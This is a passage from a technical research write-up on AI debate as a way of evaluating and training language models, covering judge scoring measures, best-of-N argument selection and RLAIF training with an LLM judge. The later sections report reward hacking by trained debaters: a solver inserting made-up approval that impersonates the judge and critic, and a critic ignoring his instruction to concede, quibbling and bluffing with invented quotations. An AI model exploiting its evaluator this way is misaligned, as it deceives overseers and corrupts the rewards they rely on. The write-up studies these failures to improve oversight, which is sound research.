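Here $p_\top$ and $p_\bot$ are the judge's probabilities for the true and the false answer, each after a model has argued for it. A judge that fully accepts every argument has $p_\top = p_\bot = 1$, so its ASD is zero.

This formula needs a probability for each case, since a bare verdict turns one of the logarithms into $\ln 0$ whenever the judge rejects what it heard. Even with real probabilities, a single value near zero can dominate the average. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore use Brier scores in practice:

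$$\mathrm{ASD}_{\text{Brier}} = -\bigl[(1-p_\top)^2 + p_\bot^2\bigr] + \bigl[p_\top^2 + (1-p_\bot)^2\bigr] = 2\,(p_\top - p_\bot)$$

The last step, which the paper does not state explicitly, comes from expanding the squares. It means that an experimenter who has only verdicts can still calculate the average. In a consultancy, $p_\top$ is then the share of honest consultants the judge believes and $p_\bot$ is the share of dishonest consultants it believes, so the result is twice Youden's J.

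There is also a simple link to mean probability. If every question has one honest and one dishonest run, the judge's mean probability on the correct answer is $m = (p_\top + 1 - p_\bot)/2$, which makes the Brier version equal to $4m - 2$. The table applies this to the published results, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Protocol | ASD, Brier version | Mean probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
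| Judge alone | 1.235 | 0.81 |
| One argument for one side | 1.229 | 0.81 |
| Consultancy, four variants | 0.283 to 0.367 | 0.57 to 0.59 |
| Debate, four variants | 1.366 to 1.423 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

On this scale, debate improves on the unaided judge by only three to five points. Its lead over consultancy is far larger, mostly because consultancy did so badly. A single argument for one side left the judge about as good as it was alone, while a conversation with the consultant made it much worse. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate.

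An earlier experiment from the same code repository, *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, measured judge accuracy on 100 problems of the same kind. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat the judge alone. Debate's lead over consultancy was much larger in the later paper, but the models and the form of consultancy had changed along with the measure, so the larger lead doesn't show that the new measure is more sensitive.

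Because the Brier version is mean probability on another scale, it handles confident mistakes just as poorly. For the example's four debates and four consultancies, it gives debate 0.50 and consultancy 0.85, assuming half of the consultants were honest. These scores use the formula printed in the paper, and the accompanying software could treat the two runs differently. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work also look at the worst cases, where a single confident mistake would be visible.

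The paper doesn't explain how it obtained the judge's probabilities. They can't be stated confidence, because the printed prompt limits the judge's reply to the symbol of the correct option. The published scores also rule out assigning 100% to the chosen answer and 0% to the other. With that method, an ASD of 1.235 would mean that the unaided judge was wrong 19% of the time, and its Brier score, summed over both answers, would be 0.38. The paper reports 0.238, so the judge must have given many answers a probability between 0% and 100%.

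That leaves token probabilities or vote fractions. Token probabilities are much more likely, since the paper mentions no repeated verdicts and OpenAI's models of that generation returned logprobs. If so, the results also depend on whether GPT-4o-mini was likely to write an option symbol next, which the paper doesn't report. To repeat the experiment with a judge that returns only text, an experimenter would have to ask for a written probability in each run, and the scores would probably differ somewhat even if the judge were equally good.

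### What a study should report

The most useful thing that researchers can publish is a file with one row per verdict. Other people can then calculate whichever measure they prefer. Each row needs the following:

| Record | What others can work out from it |
|---|---|
| The question, the correct answer, and which answer came first | Accuracy in each order and position bias |
| The protocol, what each model argued for, and whether it chose that side | Results for honest and dishonest arguers, Youden's J, and agent score difference |
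| The judge's exact version, settings and full prompt, including whether it reasoned first | Whether a difference comes from the protocol or from the judge |
| The judge's complete reply, the parsed verdict, and any retry | Invalid and undecided verdicts, and the effect of counting them differently |
| The probability before any rounding or cap, and how the experimenter obtained it | Brier and log scores, calibration, and accuracy at any coverage |

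Each verdict needs a record of where its probability came from, because the source can change within a study. *MADRAG* (2026) describes an essay-scoring system in which an advocate and a sceptic argue before a judge. For models that return logprobs, the system takes each debater's confidence from the probability of the first token in its reply, even when that token is a word like "As". For GPT-5, it uses the confidence the model states. If GPT-5 appeared more confident than another model in this system, the difference could come from the change of method alone.

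When researchers can't release the file, a few summary figures are enough for most purposes. For accept-or-reject verdicts, they should give four counts per protocol: correct answers accepted, correct answers rejected, wrong answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. Readers can calculate accuracy, macro-F1 and J from these counts. For choices between two answers, researchers should report accuracy, a Brier score and the share of undecided and unreadable verdicts. Every comparison should include results for the judge working alone and, if a model proposes an answer, for the judge seeing that answer without any arguments.

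Error bars have to account for several verdicts on the same question. Kenton and colleagues average over the two orders of each question before calculating their intervals, and Elasky and colleagues resample whole questions. The number of comparisons also matters. Elasky and colleagues made about 30 without correcting for this across the whole study, but they note that their three main positive results remain significant after a correction for the five main comparisons.

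Running a second judge prompt on the same transcripts takes little compute, since the debates don't have to be generated again. It would have revealed the halved lead in the Qwen results straight away. Researchers should also choose their main measure, their cut-offs and their treatment of undecided verdicts before seeing any results. Otherwise they could use the eight probabilities in the opening example to report a win for either protocol.

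## Selecting and training debaters from text verdicts

Experimenters also use a judge's verdicts to improve the debaters. In best-of-N selection, a debater writes N candidate arguments and a scorer keeps the best one. In reinforcement learning, the verdicts become rewards. Both uses require more information from a verdict than measuring accuracy does, since accuracy depends only on which side the judge picks. Selection also requires distinguishing a good winning argument from an excellent one, and if both score "win", the experimenter can only pick between them at random.

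### Choosing the best of N arguments

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to score each candidate argument separately. They placed the argument in the transcript opposite a stock reply ("My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong"), asked the model which answer was correct, and used the logprob of the letter for the candidate's answer as the score. Like the judge, the model had no access to the story.

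In one published example, two candidate arguments support the claim that a story's narrator does not see a con man as a hero. Their logprobs were −0.00015 and −0.048, or probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. Both would win a forced choice, and many repeated votes would be needed to tell them apart, because the weaker argument would still win ten votes out of ten 62% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) had no token probabilities from their debater model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they showed it four candidate arguments at once and asked it to name the most persuasive. They also thought it more principled to compare real arguments with each other than with a dummy argument. Naming one argument avoids ties but doesn't show how close the others came.

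| | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per turn | Usually up to 16 | 4 |
| Scorer's output | Logprob for each candidate | Letter of the best candidate |
| Scorer | GPT-4-Turbo, also the main judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro, also the debater |
| Tasks | One, with a hidden story | Nine, six of them with no hidden text |
| Effect on judge accuracy in debate | Rose as debaters became more persuasive | No substantial change |

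In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, selection lowered judge accuracy in consultancy, the opposite of its effect in debate, because it helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. In the 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, choosing the best of four made debaters more persuasive but didn't significantly improve accuracy. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

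The difference in readouts alone can't explain the different results. With a perfect scorer, the best of 16 candidates lies at the 94th percentile on average, and the best of four at only the 80th. The tasks also differ, and judges depend more on the debaters when the text is hidden. The choice of scorer matters too. When Khan and colleagues scored arguments with GPT-4-Base instead but kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell, although both scorers supplied logprobs. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant gain even with Gemini 1.5 Pro in both roles, so a mismatch between scorer and judge isn't the whole explanation either. Neither study isolated the readout, which would require giving one model the same arguments and selecting once by logprob and once by name.

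### A study with 50 solutions per question

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection as a cheap substitute for training debaters. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest version, it also wrote 20 rebuttals of each critique, which brought the cost to about $500 per question.

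The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model that had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The score was the rescaled token probability of "yes". Judging cost only about $3 per question. (Older Qwen3 judges often weren't about to give a verdict at the first token, so anyone copying this design should check that first.)

With a large pool of scored solutions, the researchers could calculate the effect of selection without generating more. Rank the $N$ solutions from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), draw $n$ of them at random with replacement, and keep the highest-ranked one. The solution with rank $r$ is the one kept with probability

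$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above $r$. Subtracting the second term removes the cases where every draw ranks below $r$. With $N = 50$ and $n = 10$, the top solution is kept 18% of the time, compared with 2% under random choice. The critic's selection works the same way but favours critiques that lower the solution's score. Each solution's final score is its average score over the critiques, weighted by how likely the critic is to choose each one.

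Arcadia Alignment measured how often the selected solution was correct, not how often the judge was right. Without a critic, stronger selection led the judge to accept more of the selected solutions on the programming questions, even though fewer were correct. On the puzzles, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic countered the judge's errors on programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on proofs.

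Choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference, although the method was too noisy to detect a small gain. A follow-up analysis posted with the study found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped most.

One published example shows how much a single critique can change a judge's score. A program had to calculate the expected number of random steps to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The solution used a guessed formula that happened to fit the one sample case. When the critic found no counterexample, the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In another critique, the critic claimed that for two arms of length one the true answer is 4 but the formula gives 6, and the score fell to zero.

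Arcadia Alignment describes this as a successful counterexample, but the true answer is 5. It takes one step to reach the first tip, one to return to the centre, and three more on average to reach the other tip. The judge correctly rejected the formula, but the argument it accepted contained a wrong number.

### How serious ties are

Arcadia Alignment used judges that answer in a single word because these give smooth scores. The researchers admit that this set-up is less realistic, since real training would use a judge that reasons before its verdict. They could have sampled a reasoning judge several times, but they say many solutions might then tie with five wins out of five.

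If each of 50 solutions wins a single verdict 95% of the time, the expected number that win all five verdicts is $50 \times 0.95^5 \approx 39$. Drawing ten solutions and keeping the best then gives each of the 39 tied for first a 2.6% chance of being chosen, barely more than the 2% from choosing one of the 50 at random.

If all 50 solutions really are equally convincing, though, there is nothing to rank and the ties are correct. Ties do damage when they hide real differences. Suppose that half of the solutions win 99% of verdicts and the other half win 91%. The average is still 95%, and about 39 solutions still win all five:

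| Verdicts per solution | Solutions that win every verdict | Share of those from the more convincing half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 52% |
| 5 | 39 | 60% |
| 8 | 35 | 66% |
| 20 | 24 | 84% |
| 50 | 15 | 99% |

Collecting more verdicts on each transcript solves the problem but requires many written replies. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, one question produces 50,000 transcripts. Five verdicts per transcript would therefore take 250,000 replies, and 50 would take 2.5 million.

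The objection about ties is weaker when there is a critic. Each solution's score is then an average over 50 critiques, so five verdicts per transcript add up to 250 per solution, and few solutions would win them all. A test by Arcadia Alignment on the programming questions supports this. When the researchers let the judge reason and sampled it eight times per transcript, their conclusions hardly changed. The only notable difference was better accuracy without a critic. Ties are therefore not a good enough reason to avoid reasoning judges in this kind of study.

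Using only a few verdicts per critique causes a different problem when the critic picks its strongest critique, because the lowest of several noisy scores is partly low by chance. If every critique leaves a solution with a true win rate of 95%, the lowest of ten five-verdict scores will average about 77%. The critic then looks much more effective than it is. Rescoring the chosen critique with only new verdicts removes this bias.

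Stated confidence offers more levels than a single vote, but judges tend to reuse a few round numbers. If a judge writes only 85, 90 or 95, at least 17 of the 50 solutions will share a score. Averaging the numbers from several replies would break most of these ties. None of these selection studies used stated confidence, so its value for choosing arguments is untested.

Pairwise comparison can distinguish between two solutions that the judge would accept every time. Comparing all pairs of 50 solutions in both orders takes 2,450 verdicts, while a knockout tournament takes 98. But a judge that must prefer one of two acceptable solutions may choose for reasons unrelated to correctness. Kenton and colleagues saw this in their 2026 training experiments when they gave the preferred solution a reward of 1 and the other 0. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed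 one solution at a time. The test was preliminary and had no critic, but it is a good reason not to assume comparisons are safer.

### How eight verdicts became a reward

The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind is about reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. The main danger of RLAIF is reward hacking, where a model earns higher rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

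The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The same model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. It read the exchange, reasoned step by step, and ended by naming Alice or Bob.

Alice's reward was her share of eight such verdicts and Bob's was the rest, so each could receive one of nine values from 0 to 1. Long critiques and badly formatted replies also incurred penalties. The reward used neither token probabilities nor stated confidence.

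Coarse scores matter less in training than in best-of-N selection, which acts on one score per candidate. Training averages over many exchanges, so much of the sampling error cancels out. Even a single vote would give the right reward on average, and eight votes make it less noisy. But when every solution to a problem wins all eight votes, the effort spent on that problem is wasted, because the solutions all get the same reward.

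| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

That is a gain of only two percentage points. The percentage is also uncertain because the researchers trained only once with the answer key, but three times with the judge alone and four times with debate. They add that their statistics treat several attempts at one problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

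With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while rewards kept rising, but with debate it stayed near the peak. On tasks without an answer key, nobody can see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't require stopping training at the right moment is much more useful.

### What the debaters learned to exploit

Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all cases by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

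In one example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the problem asks in how many orders the letters left after lunch could be typed. Alice answered 128 and added made-up approval from Bob and the judge, and the remark "Easy win". The judge accepted her answer, but the correct one is 704. Alice had overlooked that the ninth letter might already have been typed or might arrive later in the afternoon.

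Bob learned to exploit the judge as well. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every exchange. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

Even with the limits, the reward overrode Bob's instructions. His prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, and he sometimes complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints seldom won a majority, but they did win some votes. Two votes out of eight give Bob a reward of 0.25, whereas a reward based on the majority verdict would give him nothing. The vote fraction is a smoother signal, but it also rewards such quibbling.

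In another experiment, the researchers switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied on bluffs, including invented quotations, which easily swayed the judge. A rebuttal from Alice offset much of the damage. This is another reason not to switch off a judge's reasoning just to obtain logprobs.

Letting the judge declare a draw didn't help either. In preliminary runs, debates that allowed draws did no better than the judge alone, so allowing them shouldn't be expected to stop reward hacking.

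Some of these problems may be visible before training starts, so Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and judge first. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken.

### Rewarding a number that the judge writes

Using stated confidence as the reward would require fewer judge replies than using the vote fraction, since a single reply gives a graded score. But debaters could then increase their reward without changing any verdict. Suppose the judge accepts Alice's wrong solution in all eight replies, with an average confidence of 80%, and adding emphatic language raises that average to 95%. Her reward stays at 1 under the vote fraction but rises from 0.80 to 0.95 under stated confidence, so training on stated confidence favours the emphatic version even though the solution is still wrong.

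Ties make votes a poor way to select debaters, but they offer some protection in training, because a debater who already wins every vote gains nothing by becoming more persuasive. The protection is limited, since Alice learned to impersonate the judge under this kind of reward.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) reports that the assumption that a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown tracks correctness fails when developers train the model against its own verdicts without an answer key. A written confidence adds another weakness, because the number can rise even when the verdict stays the same.

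Even after recalibration, debaters have an incentive to raise the judge's stated confidence, because a higher stated confidence still earns a higher reward. The recalibration is also based on how the judge responded to the debaters' old arguments, so it may become less accurate as training changes those arguments.

Confidence may still work as a reward. Arnesen and colleagues based their reward on the judge's expected confidence and in 2024 reported the first improvement in judge accuracy from training debaters. But when a judge returns only text, votes from a judge that reasons are a safer starting point. The experimenter can still record stated confidence without rewarding it, and regularly test the debaters on held-out questions with known answers. If confidence or the share of votes rises on those questions but the solutions get no more accurate, the debaters are probably learning to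 persuade the judge rather than to solve the problem.
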